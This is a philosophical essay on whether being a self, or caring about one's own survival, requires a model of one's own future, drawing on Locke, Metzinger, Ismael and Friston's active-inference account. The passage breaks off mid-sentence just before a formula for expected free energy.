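# Does having a self, or caring about one's survival, require a model of one's own future?

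## What exactly is being claimed?

A self-model is a system's representation of its own body, states or capacities, which it uses to guide what it does. People and many animals plausibly have self-models of some kind, and engineers have built them into robots. A number of philosophers and neuroscientists think that self-models explain how there come to be subjects, meaning creatures with a point of view and a stake in what happens to them. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger traces the point of view to a self-model that its owner cannot recognise as a model, and the neuroscientist Karl Friston has proposed that self-consciousness belongs to systems that model the consequences of actions they have not yet taken. A creature that represents its body as it is now may be unable to represent how that body will be tonight. The dispute is largely about whether being a self, or caring about one's own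 survival, requires this further ability.

Suppose a vole has an hour of daylight left before a freezing night. A dry, roomy hollow log is close by, but it is open at one end. A burrow with a narrow entrance lies across a clearing where owls hunt, and the earth around it will hold some warmth until morning. To choose well, the vole has to be right about itself as well as the shelters: whether it will fit through the burrow's entrance, whether it can cross the clearing fast enough, and whether its fat would last until dawn in the log.

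The vole could reach the burrow by habit. If holes that smell of earth have been warm in the past, the smell alone may draw it there, without the vole needing to represent anything about itself. It could instead use a model of its present self, including its size and tiredness, to rule out holes that are too small or too far away. Or it could represent itself in the log at four in the morning, with its fat nearly gone, and reject the log for that reason. Only a vole that does this has a projected self-model, which is a model of the system in a situation that has not happened yet, with predictions about how the system will fare there.

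An observer can't tell from one good choice which kind of vole this is. Koban, Gianaros and colleagues (2021), in *The self in context*, contrast simple associations between cues and rewards with representations of a whole situation and its hidden causes, which humans "and probably other mammals" can form. They argue that such representations carry over to new situations where the sights and smells are quite different. So if a vole that had never encountered a log avoided it when lean and accepted it when fat, that would be some evidence that the vole had more than a habit. The evidence would be weak, because hunger can itself act as a cue, and natural selection could have made voles prefer tight holes when their fat reserves are low, without any forecasting by the vole.

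Koban and colleagues use the term self-in-context model for a representation of one's present situation and what it implies for one's current and future well-being. In their example, a person learns that a stock market crash has wiped out their life savings, and their blood pressure rises even though nothing has physically touched them. The term is broader than "projected self-model" because it also covers how one is doing now. Evidence that an animal has a self-in-context model does not show how far into the future the model extends.

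### Models and predictions

A model is something whose parts or states correspond to those of another thing closely enough that one can learn about that thing by working on the model. Kenneth Craik, a Scottish psychologist who wrote during the Second World War, gave the example of the liner *Queen Mary*, whose designers tried out plans on a small model in a tank because using full-sized liners would have been far too expensive. He thought that nervous systems are useful for a similar reason. An animal that carries in its head a small-scale model of the world and of its own possible actions can try out alternatives there, and it isn't harmed if one of them proves fatal in the model. A prediction, in this sense, is whatever the model yields about something the system has not yet observed, and it need not be conscious or in words.

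An old-fashioned thermostat works without a model of the future. A metal strip bends as the room cools, closing a circuit that starts the furnace. When the room has warmed, the strip straightens and the furnace stops. The strip's shape tracks the current temperature, but nothing in the device represents the temperature in an hour or what would happen if the furnace stayed off, so it can't compare two courses of action.

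Suppose an engineer gives the thermostat a weather forecast and a figure for how fast the house loses heat, so that it can predict the temperature at dawn and start the furnace early. It now has a model of the house, but not of itself. If the engineer also has it read its own battery level and calculate whether the charge will last the night, it has a very simple projected self-model. Few people would conclude that it now cares whether its battery runs out. Anyone who thinks a projected self-model is enough for concern about one's survival must either accept that conclusion or explain what the thermostat still lacks.

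### Three claims and how each could fail

The idea that subjects are creatures that model their own futures can be any of the following:

1. A projected self-model is necessary for being a self.
2. A projected self-model is necessary for normative concern. A system has normative concern when it treats outcomes as better or worse for itself, so that it can succeed or fail by a standard of its own.
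3. A projected self-model is sufficient for concern for persistence, which is normative concern about the system's own continued existence.

Claim 1 is false if there is a self without a projected self-model. A person who had lost all ability to represent their own future, but still perceived, acted and suffered as a self, would be a counterexample. A machine that has a projected self-model but is not a self would not be one, because claim 1 does not imply that having the model is enough to be a self.

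A creature would refute claim 2 if things went well or badly for it by its own standard and it never represented its own future. A bacterium that swims towards sugar is an obvious candidate, but people will dispute whether the standard is the bacterium's own or comes from the biologist who describes it.

Claim 3 fails if some system accurately predicts its own end and is indifferent to it. The improved thermostat is a simple candidate. An artificial agent that could foresee and prevent its own shutdown, but treated shutdown and continued operation alike, would be a stronger candidate because nobody could object that its model was too crude.

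A person can accept claim 2 and reject claim 3 by holding that forecasts are one part of concern but produce none unless the system also has something else, such as a body to keep alive. A more modest claim is that a projected self-model is necessary for concern *for persistence*. Claim 2 implies this, but the reverse does not hold, because a vole might mind the cold a great deal and have no attitude toward ceasing to exist. Evidence that only creatures with foresight worry about death would therefore support the modest claim but not claim 2.

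"Necessary" is ambiguous too. The claim may be that the concept of a self includes foresight, in which case a coherent imaginary case of a self without foresight is enough to refute it. Or it may be that actual nervous systems cannot produce a self without foresight, in which case the counterexample has to be a real patient or animal.

### Senses of "self"

According to the entry on the self in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the contributors to a single scholarly exchange in the 1990s used roughly 26 notions of self between them. Three notions are enough to assess Claim 1.

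The minimal self is the sense of being the one who is perceiving and acting now, without any thought of past or future. Shaun Gallagher's *Philosophical conceptions of the self* (2000) defines it as consciousness of oneself as an immediate subject of experience, "unextended in time". The bodily self is the living body as its owner feels it, moves it and locates it among other things. The extended self is oneself represented as the same individual at different times. The term comes from Ulric Neisser's *Five kinds of self-knowledge* (1988), which bases the extended self on memory and anticipation and distinguishes it from an "ecological" self that we perceive directly in relation to our immediate surroundings.

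For the extended self, claim 1 is close to true by definition, because nobody can represent themselves as the same individual today and next week without representing themselves next week. But a person might represent only their past and still have an incomplete extended self, and representing that one will exist next week falls short of predicting how one will fare. Still, anyone who defends claim 1 for the extended self alone is mainly telling us how they use the word "self". Philipp Rau (2016), in *The Author, Not the Tale*, comes close to doing this when he identifies the self with a system of higher-level self-monitoring functions that include the capacity to represent oneself over time. He adds that these functions rest on simpler kinds of self-representation, which are widespread among species, and a critic of claim 1 can reply that a creature with the simpler kinds is already a self.

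The experience of a minimal self may depend on prediction, even though its definition leaves out the future and so seems to make claim 1 false. Gallagher draws on a model by the psychologist Chris Frith. When the brain commands the arm to move, it also keeps a copy of the command and uses it to forecast the movement before any sensation returns from the arm. If the forecast matches what the person intended, the person has a sense of agency, of being the one who causes the movement. A separate comparison with the sensations that then arrive gives a sense of ownership, of being the one whose arm is moving. On this account, some people with schizophrenia have trouble with the forecast but not with the later comparison, so they feel their own arm moving under somebody else's control.

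This supports claim 1 less than it may seem to. The forecast covers only the movement under way, and it concerns where an arm will be, not how its owner will fare. Ownership also survives when the forecast is wrong, so at least part of the minimal self does not depend on the forecast. Some philosophers reject the notion of a minimal self, and *Minimal self-consciousness and the flying man argument* reports that a number of theorists have complained that nobody has defined it well. That paper also counts bodily self-awareness as part of the minimal self, so the line between the minimal and the bodily self is not sharp.

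Many scientists who write about "the self" are studying a representation. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science entry points out that much neuroscience of minimal selfhood is research on models of the environment relative to the organism. If "self" just meant "self-model", selves would trivially need self-models of some kind, but this would not tell us whether there is a subject.

A representation can also be about its owner without presenting its owner *as itself*. The entry on self-consciousness in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of Oedipus, who knew that the killer of Laius would meet a terrible fate but did not know that he was the killer. His behaviour changed only when he learned that the fate was his own. By the same reasoning, if a computer predicts that machine number seven will be shut down, and it is machine number seven, it has a projected self-model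 only if it uses the prediction as one about itself.

### Locke's definition of a person

John Locke, in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689), defined a person as a thinking being with reason and reflection that "can consider itself as itself, the same thinking thing, in different times and places". The definition appears in Book II, chapter 27, where Locke asks what makes someone the same person over time. His answer is sameness of consciousness, whatever substance that consciousness is in. Most of his cases concern remembered actions for which someone may deserve reward or punishment, though he allows that consciousness can extend to actions "past or to come".

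Locke would probably have called the vole an animal rather than a person. For him, an animal stays the same animal as long as the same life continues, even as its matter changes. His definition of a person therefore supports claim 1 for persons, the beings we hold to account, but doesn't rule out a simpler kind of self in creatures that cannot think about themselves at other times.

In the same chapter, Locke ties consciousness to concern. The self is conscious of pleasure and pain and capable of happiness and misery, "and so is concerned for itself, as far as that consciousness extends". We are concerned for our limbs because we feel what happens to them, so we care no more about a severed hand than about any other piece of matter. He then imagines that someone's little finger is cut off and their consciousness goes with it. The finger would be the person, and it would have no concern for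 the rest of the body, even if that body lived on with a consciousness of its own.

Locke's order of explanation matters for claim 2. He first derives concern from the capacity to feel pleasure and pain, then uses the reach of consciousness to settle how much that concern covers. He does not discuss a creature conscious only of its present, but his formula, taken literally, implies that such a creature would have concern for itself, limited to the present. A projected self-model would extend the concern the creature already has.

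### Senses of "concern"

A sleeping vole shivers when its temperature drops. This is regulation, meaning activity that keeps a system's vital conditions within the limits it needs to survive. A thermostat also regulates, but it regulates a room, and its own existence does not depend on the result. Regulation does not obviously involve feeling, but felt caring does, as when the vole is awake and finds the cold unpleasant and the warm burrow a relief. A person who lies awake wondering whether they will live to see the spring has reflective concern about whether they will go on existing, which requires them to think of themselves at a later time.

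Neuroscientists will not be able to separate regulation from felt caring by brain region. Wager and colleagues (2009) distinguish systems that relate events to the organism's prospects and generate feelings from systems that drive the body's autonomic and hormonal responses, but they report that the two correspond closely and that several of the same regions are prominent in both. Activity in one of those regions therefore does not settle whether the animal feels anything.

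Whether claim 2 is true depends largely on which of these counts as normative concern. If regulation is enough, then any organism that keeps itself alive has normative concern, and claim 2 is false unless regulation requires a projected self-model. If felt caring is required, claim 2 becomes a factual question about whether a creature can suffer or enjoy anything without representing its future. If reflective concern is required, claim 2 is true but fairly uninteresting.

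In *The importance of what we care about*, the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt (1982) uses "caring" in a demanding sense, in which to care about a thing is to guide oneself by it over time. He contrasts this with desire, which can exist for a moment and has "no inherent persistence". The vole's wish to be out of the wind would count as a desire. B. Scot Rousse (2016), in *Care, Death, and Time in Heidegger and Frankfurt*, quotes Frankfurt as holding that a person who cares about something "necessarily considers himself as having a future". This can look like support for claim 2, but Frankfurt's thesis is about creatures that organise a life around what matters to them, and it does not address felt caring.

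According to Rousse, Frankfurt thinks that an instinct for self-preservation, the "love of living", underlies everything else we care about, so he doesn't think that the concern for staying alive comes from a view of the future either. Martin Heidegger, the German philosopher with whom Rousse compares him, would have rejected the appeal to instinct. But like Frankfurt, he thought that to care is to press on into the future, and that we do so from what already matters to us. Neither view supports claim 3, since on both something has to matter before the future can matter.

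These claims are about a creature's own concern for its survival, which is separate from the reasons others have to be concerned for it. A newborn baby has no thought of next winter's diseases, but her parents have excellent reasons to have her vaccinated. Thomas Nagel argued in *Death* (1970) that if death is an evil, it is because of the goods it deprives us of, and one can be deprived of a good without ever having thought about it. An individual has an interest in continued life, in the sense used here, when going on living would be good for it, whether or not it wants to. Some philosophers who write on the ethics of killing deny that a creature can have such an interest, or a strong one, unless it can foresee its life, but that claim needs its own argument. Proving that the vole has no concern for its survival would not settle whether it loses something by freezing in the log.

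## How could a self-model give a system a point of view?

Suppose the vole has an accurate map of the field in its head, showing the log, the burrow and the clearing. It can't use the map to reach the burrow unless it can also tell where it is on the map. Maps in parks and stations mark the reader's location with a red dot. In *Précis of The Situated Self*, the philosopher Jenann Ismael (2011) uses the dot to explain what a point of view is. A creature that steers by an internal model has to separate how the world is from its own location in the world, and keep updating that location as it moves.

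The dot works because it marks the point on the map that lies exactly on top of the place it represents. Any map that lies inside the area it depicts has such a point. Ismael calls this a fixed point and compares it to −40 degrees, the only temperature that has the same number in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Someone who knows this and the size of a degree on each scale can convert any other temperature. Similarly, a hiker who can find her position on the map and turn it the right way round can match the rest of it to the hills. "Here" and "now" play the same role in thought as the dot does on the map, since a thought about "here" occurs at the place it is about.

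Ismael concludes that "I" marks the standpoint from which we use our model of the world, rather than naming something inside us that owns our experiences. On this view, our thoughts and impressions belong together because they fall under that standpoint. At first the standpoint is only a position in space. Memories, tastes and values build up around it as the creature acts and sees what happens.

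A driverless car tracks its position in a model of the road and uses it to steer, but few people believe that anything is near or far, or good or bad, *for the car*. Locating itself in a model may be necessary for a system to have a point of view, but anyone who wants to use self-models to explain what makes a system a subject has to add something more.

### Metzinger's theory

In *The Subjectivity of Subjective Experience*, Metzinger (2004) tries to explain three features of ordinary experience, which he calls mineness, selfhood and perspectivalness. Mineness is the sense that our limbs and thoughts belong to us. Selfhood is the sense of being someone, which we have before we begin to think about ourselves. Perspectivalness means that our experience has a centre, and that each of us seems to be that centre.

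He starts with a system that builds a model of the world that includes a model of itself. In humans, the self-model covers posture, emotions and thoughts. It can switch off, and waking up in the morning is the self-model switching back on. Some of it may operate unconsciously, and the conscious part is whatever the brain has integrated into its overall model of the world.

On this theory, a person experiences a thing as their own when the brain includes it in the self-model. If the brain fails to include it, that experience should be missing, and Metzinger describes several such cases. One is a 68-year-old woman who had a stroke in the corpus callosum, the band of fibres joining the two halves of the brain. Her left hand crushed cups, unbuttoned her gown and fought with her right hand while she was answering the phone. She said it was as if someone "from the moon" were controlling it. In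 Metzinger's view, she still felt the arm was hers, but her brain could not fit the causes of its movements into her self-model, so she did not experience the movements as her own actions. Frith's model of movement, which has separate comparisons for agency and ownership, also allows a person to feel that a limb is theirs without feeling that they control it.

Nothing so far explains why experience centres on the self-model. The vole may also have a detailed model of the owl, but its experience does not centre on the owl. Metzinger's answer is that only the self-model receives continuous input from inside the system. The vole perceives owls only some of the time, but signals from its muscles, gut and organs of balance arrive for as long as it is conscious, and they give its experience a stable background.

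The brain seems to produce some of this input by itself. Metzinger cites the psychologist Ronald Melzack's finding that at least 20 per cent of people with a limb missing from birth feel a phantom limb, as do half of those who had an amputation before the age of six. A limb that never existed cannot have sent signals, so the brains of people born without the limb probably had an innate plan of the body. The self-model is therefore anchored partly in the body and partly in a pattern of activity that stands in for the body.

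The next step is transparency. A representation is transparent when the system using it cannot recognise it as a representation. Someone looking at a cup is aware of the cup but not of the processing that lets them see it. In a lucid dream, by contrast, the dreamer knows that the scenery is imaginary. Metzinger suggests that perceptual processing is too fast and reliable for introspection to catch its earlier stages. He adds that there was no evolutionary pressure to change this, since animals that mistook their models for the world itself did well enough.

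Metzinger argues that the self-model is mostly transparent too. A woman sitting in a chair experiences herself sitting there, not a model of a sitting woman. He claims that any system that cannot recognise its basic representation of itself as a representation will inevitably take its content to be itself, and that this is how the sense of being someone arises. He therefore predicts that if a conscious system's self-model became fully opaque while everything else stayed the same, the system would no longer experience itself as a self. Conscious thinking is already opaque, since we know that our thoughts are thoughts, which is why a reader can accept Metzinger's theory and still feel exactly as before.

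Finally, the system represents a relation between itself and an object. When the vole sees the owl, its model has to contain the vole, the owl and the vole seeing the owl. Metzinger compares this relation to an arrow that points from the self to whatever it is attending to, hearing or trying to do. The arrow can also point back at the self, as in introspection. The self-model is then no longer just the most stable thing in the world-model, because things now appear *to* it. Metzinger predicts that if the arrow disappeared, there might still be conscious states, but they would not belong to a first-person perspective.

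### Does a self exist beyond the model?

Metzinger concludes that "no such things as selves exist in the world". On his account, some organisms have transparent self-models, whose content makes them believe they have or are a self. He calls the self "an illusion which is no one's illusion", but admits that the metaphor contains a logical mistake, because an illusion requires someone who is fooled by it. He means that nobody inside the head is watching the self-model and drawing the wrong conclusion.

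Ismael also rejects the inner owner, but she keeps the word "self" for the standpoint that remains, and she criticises the view that selves are merely useful fictions. She and Metzinger disagree here mainly about what should be called a self. Guillot (2016), in *I Me Mine*, mentions other philosophers who identify the self with the whole animal rather than with something inside it. On that view, the vole's self is the vole, so it is real. Metzinger's theory might show that we don't need a soul or an inner spectator to explain why we feel like someone, but it would take a further argument to show that "self" can't refer to the organism that has the model.

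This affects claim 1, that a projected self-model is necessary for being a self. If there are no selves, the claim isn't about anything. It is fairer to Metzinger to ask what is necessary for the experience of being someone.

### The geometry of a point of view

Metzinger says little about the shape of a perspective, but Williford, Bennequin and colleagues (2018), in *The Projective Consciousness Model and Phenomenal Selfhood*, argue that the shape is essential. The space we move through is roughly Euclidean, so no point in it is special and parallel lines never meet. But we experience space from a "here", and we see railway tracks converge towards a horizon. Williford and colleagues therefore propose that conscious experience has the structure of a projective space, the kind artists use when they draw in perspective.

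In projective geometry, four numbers describe a point, and multiplying all four by the same nonzero number leaves the point unchanged. A point *x* metres to the right, *y* metres up and *z* metres ahead can be written as (*x*, *y*, *z*, 1). A change of viewpoint mixes these numbers. One of the simplest changes swaps the last two, giving (*x*, *y*, 1, *z*). Dividing all four by *z* gives (*x*/*z*, *y*/*z*, 1/*z*, 1). A rail one metre to the right now appears half a metre to the right when it is two metres ahead, and a tenth of a metre to the right when it is ten metres ahead. Far enough ahead, the offsets of this rail and the one on the left are both practically zero, so the rails appear to meet.

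The origin, where all four numbers are zero, is not in the projective space, although every line of projection passes through it. Williford and colleagues use this to explain why the place we look from is so hard to find. It usually seems to be somewhere behind the eyes, but we never see it as an object, just as a camera's position doesn't appear in its photographs. They warn against inferring that a hidden observer must be at the origin, which is a feature of the geometry.

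The same operations can compute how things would look from elsewhere, which lets a person imagine the far side of a building, or themselves as a friend across the table sees them. Williford and colleagues combine the geometry with an account of how agents choose actions by predicting the results. They also argue that the geometry supplies a basic self-awareness, because every point the subject aims at from the origin also "aims back" at it.

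That last step is doubtful. Video games use the same four-number arithmetic to draw their scenes, and the relation between "here" and "there" is as reversible in a game as in a mind. The geometry may describe what any point of view is like without explaining why there is one. Williford and colleagues partly accept this. They hold that all consciousness fits their model, but that a simple simulation of the model need not be conscious, since it may lack the necessary scale and complexity.

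### What happens when the self-model changes

If the self-model determines how we seem to ourselves, changing the model should change how we seem to ourselves. Weightless astronauts can lose their sense of which end of their body is up. According to Metzinger, a colleague can restore it by briefly touching the sole of their foot, or reverse it by tapping them on the head. Without gravity, the brain has so little information about the body's orientation that a single touch is enough to determine which end feels up.

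The neuroscientist Vilayanur Ramachandran produced a more striking change in a man named Philip, who had a phantom left arm that he could not move. Ramachandran stood a mirror upright in a box and asked Philip to put his right hand on one side and imagine the phantom on the other. The reflection of his right hand then appeared where his left hand would have been. When Ramachandran told him to move both arms together, Philip cried out that he could feel his left elbow and wrist moving. The phantom froze when he closed his eyes and moved again when he opened them. Since Philip had no left arm, Metzinger holds that his self-model moved.

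The full-body illusion, which Bigna Lenggenhager, Metzinger and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2007, changes a person's sense of where their whole body is. Williford and colleagues discuss virtual-reality experiments of this kind, in which conflicting sensory signals make people experience their viewpoint and their body in different places. Their explanation is that the brain settles on a kind of third-person view that it normally uses only in imagination, because this makes the best sense of the signals. The illusion suggests that our sense of where we are has two parts, where we are looking from and where our body feels as if it is. The two locations are usually the same, so we rarely notice the difference.

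None of these cases shows that the model creates the subject. The experimenters changed what Philip felt about his arm, but he was there throughout, disappointed when the arm froze and delighted when it moved. Similarly, moving the red dot on a map changes where the hiker thinks she is, but she already exists. Supporting the stronger conclusion would require cases in which the subject disappears along with the self-model.

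Metzinger thinks there may be cases of experience without a self. In the psychiatric condition of complete depersonalisation, and in some mystical states, people report that experience continued without a self at its centre. He also points out that this evidence is problematic, because these people claim to remember, as part of their own lives, an episode in which they were absent.

### The objection from pre-reflective self-awareness

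*Are animals persons?* (Rowlands, 2016) uses an example from the philosopher David Kaplan to show that one can be aware of oneself and be wrong about who it is. A man sees a reflection in a shop window and thinks, "That man's pants are on fire!" Then he realises that he is the man. This mistake does not seem possible with pain, since nobody feels a pain and then has to find out whose it is.

Rowlands infers that there are two kinds of self-awareness. In reflective self-awareness, a person makes their body or one of their mental states the object of a further act, such as looking at it or thinking about it. Pre-reflective self-awareness is built into experiences of other things. Someone who sees a book as a book, rather than a cardboard front, expects the spine to come into view if they move to one side. That expectation involves them, although they are looking at the book and not at themselves.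 An empty chair looks suitable for sitting on only to a creature with a body of roughly the right size and shape, so seeing it that way is already a way of being aware of one's body, as something one sees *with*. The philosopher Dan Zahavi goes further. In a passage that Guillot quotes, he identifies the most basic self with the "first-personal givenness" of experience, meaning the way an experience is present only to the person who has it.

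This suggests an objection to self-model theories. Like the reflection in the window, a self-model seems to be a representation that happens to be of the system that has it. To get a sense of being *me* from it, the system would have to recognise the figure in the model as itself, which it could do only by comparing the figure with something it already knew about itself. If that knowledge came from another self-model, the same problem would arise, so some self-awareness must not come from a model. Williford and colleagues credit the philosopher Manfred Frank with the related demand that a theory explain how a conscious being knows it is the very being it is. They concede that their own model does not fully meet this demand.

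Rowlands has another argument, about what unites a mind. The thoughts that the sky is blue, that it will rain later, that I will take the boat to the island and that I will go snorkelling early might all belong to one person, or two people might have two each. Adding a fifth thought, that the other four belong together, wouldn't unite them, because something would then have to make the fifth thought belong with them.

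### The self-model theorist's reply

The objection assumes that something inside the system looks at the self-model and identifies the figure in it. Metzinger denies this. The model is about the system because it gets its input from the system's body and the system uses it to control that body. Because the model is transparent, the system never encounters a mere figure that it would have to identify. Ismael makes a similar point about a frog's image of a fly. The frog doesn't need a rule that matches the image to flies, because the image is already connected in the right way to flies and to what the frog does about them. The man at the window does have to work out who he is looking at, because he doesn't use the reflection to control his body.

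I think this would be a good answer to the regress, were it not for one thing it leaves out.

Metzinger's account explains how a model can be about its owner without any act of recognition, but not why the owner should experience anything. A driverless car's sensors feed its model of itself, the car steers by that model, and nothing in the car registers that the model is a model. Metzinger can reply that the car has no conscious model of the world, and he does not claim that a self-model embedded in a world-model is sufficient for subjective experience. But then transparency explains at most why a *conscious* self-representation feels like being someone, and leaves open why any representation is conscious.

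Rowlands's argument about the four thoughts is a weaker objection to a self-model account, because it is aimed at the idea that further thoughts hold a mind together, and a self-model need not be a further thought. Several states could belong to one mind because they all feed into the same model and guide the same body, whether or not the creature thinks of them as belonging together.

Rowlands's own account of pre-reflective self-awareness may be compatible with self-models. He considers a dog that meets another dog and finds it familiar. The dog may be unable to think about itself, but if it could, it would be disposed to think "I have seen this dog before". For Rowlands, that is enough to make the dog pre-reflectively aware of itself. This is a claim about what the dog would think if it had abilities it lacks, and a self-model theorist can offer to explain what in the actual dog makes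 the claim true. Metzinger already wants to explain selfhood before reflection, so evidence that it exists does not count against him.

### Three meanings of self-awareness

Guillot argues that philosophers in this debate conflate three features of experience. An experience has *for-me-ness* if its subject is aware of it in the way that only the person having it can be. It has *me-ness* if, in having it, the subject is also aware of herself. It has *mineness* if she is aware of the experience as her own, that is, aware of the fact that it is for her. When a woman has a headache, she feels the pain, she may be aware of herself, and she may be aware that the pain is hers.

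For-me-ness does not imply the other two. Someone who sees a table is aware of the table, but it takes an argument to show that she must also be aware of herself. Guillot illustrates this with psychiatric cases. A person with depersonalisation said of a pain that "it feels as if it were somebody else's pain", and others say that they feel as though they do not exist. Drawing on work by the philosopher Alexandre Billon, Guillot suggests that their experiences have for-me-ness but lack me-ness and mineness. Some people with schizophrenia report that somebody else has put thoughts into their minds. They still speak of themselves normally, so she suggests that only mineness is missing. She presents these as coherent readings of the cases and does not claim to have proved them.

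Guillot's distinction weakens Zahavi's argument. He infers that subjects are aware of a self from the fact that their experiences are present to them. The inference works if the self is a feature of experience, but that premise is contentious because people ordinarily suppose that they have outlived most of their experiences. Rowlands faces a similar difficulty when he says that to have a sensation is to be aware that it is one's own. Perhaps nobody can mistake whose pain they feel, but this could be because they feel the pain without considering whose it is. Guillot believes that ordinary experience has all three features, so Zahavi and Rowlands may be right about most people most of the time.

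The distinction also removes the apparent contradiction in reports of selfless states. An experience could have been *for* the person who later describes it without presenting that person to herself. Metzinger calls such states non-subjective, and his claim is justified if he means that they lack me-ness. A defender of Zahavi who insists that somebody must have undergone them is talking about for-me-ness, so they can both be right. Metzinger's theory is mainly about me-ness and mineness, though he uses "mineness" to cover limbs as well as experiences. A creature plausibly needs some kind of self-model for me-ness and mineness, but nobody has shown that it needs one for an experience to be present to it at all.

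### How much of claim 1 survives

Claim 1 requires a *projected* self-model, one that forecasts how the system will fare. Metzinger's account of the first-person perspective doesn't require such forecasts. His self-model is active within a "window of presence", and one of his examples of a first-person perspective is a person hearing the refrigerator behind them. His account involves the future when the arrow points to a goal, but a creature could have a perspective on a noise without having a goal. Ismael's planner can put the dot at a future location, but being able to put it at her current location is enough to give her a standpoint.

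The best case for claim 1 is that ordinary perception involves expectations, as both Rowlands and Williford and colleagues argue. Williford and colleagues think that all experience includes some anticipation of the immediate future, and that nobody could see a book as a solid object without some grasp of how it would look from other positions. If they are right, even a minimal self anticipates the future in a limited way. But expecting to see a book's spine is a prediction about how the book will look, not about whether the person looking will be warm, hungry or alive.

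One of their simulations shows what looking further ahead can add. Two agents start in a room that is safe but offers no pleasure. A pleasant room lies beyond an unpleasant one with a pit in it. The agent that is more likely to imagine distant places hesitates at the pit, then crosses it and reaches the pleasant room, while the other keeps wandering near the start. Because the programmers gave both agents a perspective, the simulation cannot show that a perspective is possible without any imagination. But it does separate having a perspective from using it to look far ahead, since the agent that stayed behind had one too.

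## What does modelling one's own future add?

In the simulation by Williford and colleagues, the agent that stayed near the start had a point of view although it hardly looked ahead. Friston (2018) gives looking ahead a much larger role in *Am I Self-Conscious?*, where he argues that consciousness is "nothing more than inference about *my* future". If he is right, a creature that cannot forecast the results of its own actions has no experience and no self, and claim 1 looks true.

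### Friston's argument

The argument has five steps:

1. Living things keep returning to a small set of characteristic states.
2. Anything that does this moves, on average, towards the states that are most probable for it.
3. We can describe this as a system gathering evidence for its own existence.
4. A system that chooses actions by their consequences must have a model of the future.
5. A system with such a model is conscious, and also self-conscious.

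The first step is to observe that living things tend to keep returning to characteristic states. Friston compares a drop of oil in a cup of water with a drop of ink. Someone who measures the oil every three minutes finds roughly the same diameter each time, but the ink has dispersed after three minutes and can't be measured. People are like the oil, because they get up, drink coffee and go to work day after day. Corcoran, Pezzulo and Hohwy (2020), in *From allostatic agents to counterfactual cognisers*, give the example of a fish on dry land, which is far outside its characteristic states and will die unless it gets back to the water quickly. This step idealises by assuming that a long enough sample of a system's behaviour would reveal what is typical of it. The assumption fits a heartbeat better than a whole life, since caterpillars turn into moths and nobody returns to infancy. The philosopher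 Kathryn Nave denies that organisms have a fixed set of states to return to.

Step 2 is mathematics. The surprise of a state is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability of finding the system in that state and ln is the natural logarithm. Surprise in this sense measures improbability, and the system doesn't have to feel it. If a vole's temperature is normal for 99 per cent of its life, a normal temperature has a surprise of about 0.01 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. A temperature that the vole has for a thousandth of its life has a surprise of about 6.9 nats. If a system keeps to its characteristic states, it follows that its states tend to move towards low surprise. Nothing in this step requires the system to make a forecast.

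Step 3 redescribes step 2. In statistics, the evidence for a model is the probability that the model gives to the data. If we treat a vole's body as a model of the conditions in which voles live, then a vole that goes back to its burrow is collecting evidence for the model, and so for its own existence. The philosopher Jakob Hohwy calls this self-evidencing. The term applies to the oil drop too, and Friston describes even natural selection as a kind of inference. Corcoran and colleagues warn that a system we can describe in this way may not actually be carrying out any such computation. A description that fits an oil drop also cannot show that the vole has a stake in anything, though defenders of the theory welcome its breadth because they want a physics of everything that lasts. In *Conscious self-evidencing*, Hohwy accepts that both conscious and unconscious systems self-evidence, and that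 self-evidencing is not sufficient for consciousness.

Step 4 is close to a conceptual truth. Effects come after actions, so a system that picks an action for its effects has to represent something that hasn't happened yet. Friston adds that such a system will pick the action with the lowest expected surprise, because a system that did otherwise could not exist. This doesn't follow, because a vole can exist today and still eat a poisonous berry tomorrow. Step 2 describes how a lasting system behaves on average, which leaves open how it makes any particular decision, or whether it makes decisions at all.

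Friston presents step 5 as a proposal about consciousness. He contrasts a virus with a vegan. Viruses are well adapted because natural selection has eliminated the ones that weren't. A vegan can simulate several futures and choose between them, so the selection happens within one system. Friston says the vegan's model has "temporal thickness", which this account calls temporal depth. *Conscious active inference I* also uses temporal depth to distinguish conscious agents from unconscious processes.

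As evidence, Friston notes that people in a coma or under anaesthesia respond at most by reflex to what is happening at that moment. He also mentions that researchers often ask minimally conscious patients to imagine an activity such as playing tennis. Brain activity showing that a patient is imagining tennis on request is a good reason to think she is conscious, but a patient who can't imagine anything could still be conscious. Dreams are a problem for the argument from responsiveness, because dreamers have experiences while barely responding to their surroundings.

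The move from consciousness to *self*-consciousness is also a problem. Friston says a planner is self-conscious because it models the consequences of its own actions. Later in the essay, he says self-consciousness requires a model that can distinguish self from other. Both claims can be true only if every planner can make that distinction.

### Anticipating the future and choosing between futures

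A system can anticipate the future without weighing up what to do about it. Corcoran and colleagues illustrate this with three imaginary creatures loosely based on the bacterium *E. coli*.

The simplest creature can swim straight or tumble, which points it in a random new direction. It has a fixed expectation of being surrounded by nutrients. It keeps going if its latest sample of the water is richer than the one before, and otherwise it tumbles. Because it remembers so little, a trivial dip in nutrients can make it tumble out of a good patch.

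A more complex creature has an internal clock. Its surroundings get colder and thicker at night, so swimming takes more energy, and over time it comes to do the chemistry that uses a lot of energy during the day. It slows down in the evening before the cold arrives, even if the evening is unusually warm. Horses similarly grow a winter coat as the days shorten, without deciding to. With the clock, the creature can prepare for the night without ever comparing two courses of action.

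The most sophisticated creature does compare them. Suppose that sunlight dries up the patches of food. This creature can simulate what would happen if it tumbled in a sunny world and in a shady one, judge which world is more like the actual one, and act accordingly. In the shade, it might put up with dwindling food rather than risk tumbling into the sun.

Corcoran and colleagues reserve "cognition" for creatures that can do this. They mention evidence that rodents, crows and primates can, and note that real *E. coli* are much more sophisticated than the simplest creature. They would count a bacterium as cognitive if experiments showed that it sought out information to plan its route. Other researchers who use the same framework think anticipatory regulation of the body already counts as cognition. *Cognitive science meets the mark of the cognitive* describes this disagreement as part of a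 much larger debate about what cognition is.

The simplest creature poses the same problem for claim 2 as the bacterium that swims towards sugar. The creature has no model of the future, and it can still fail to find the nutrients it "expects". A defender of claim 2 has to say that the standard it fails to meet is not its own. But in the theory, the planning creature gets its expectations in the same way, so its standard would not be its own either, unless planning makes it so.

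### Risk and ambiguity

Friston's theory includes a formula for comparing plans. Creatures can't calculate surprise directly, because they would have to know everything about the causes of their sensations. The theory therefore supposes that they minimise a substitute called variational free energy, which is never lower than the surprise and depends only on their senses and internal states. This concerns the past and present. For a plan, the equivalent is *expected* free energy, and a planner chooses the plan for which it is lowest:

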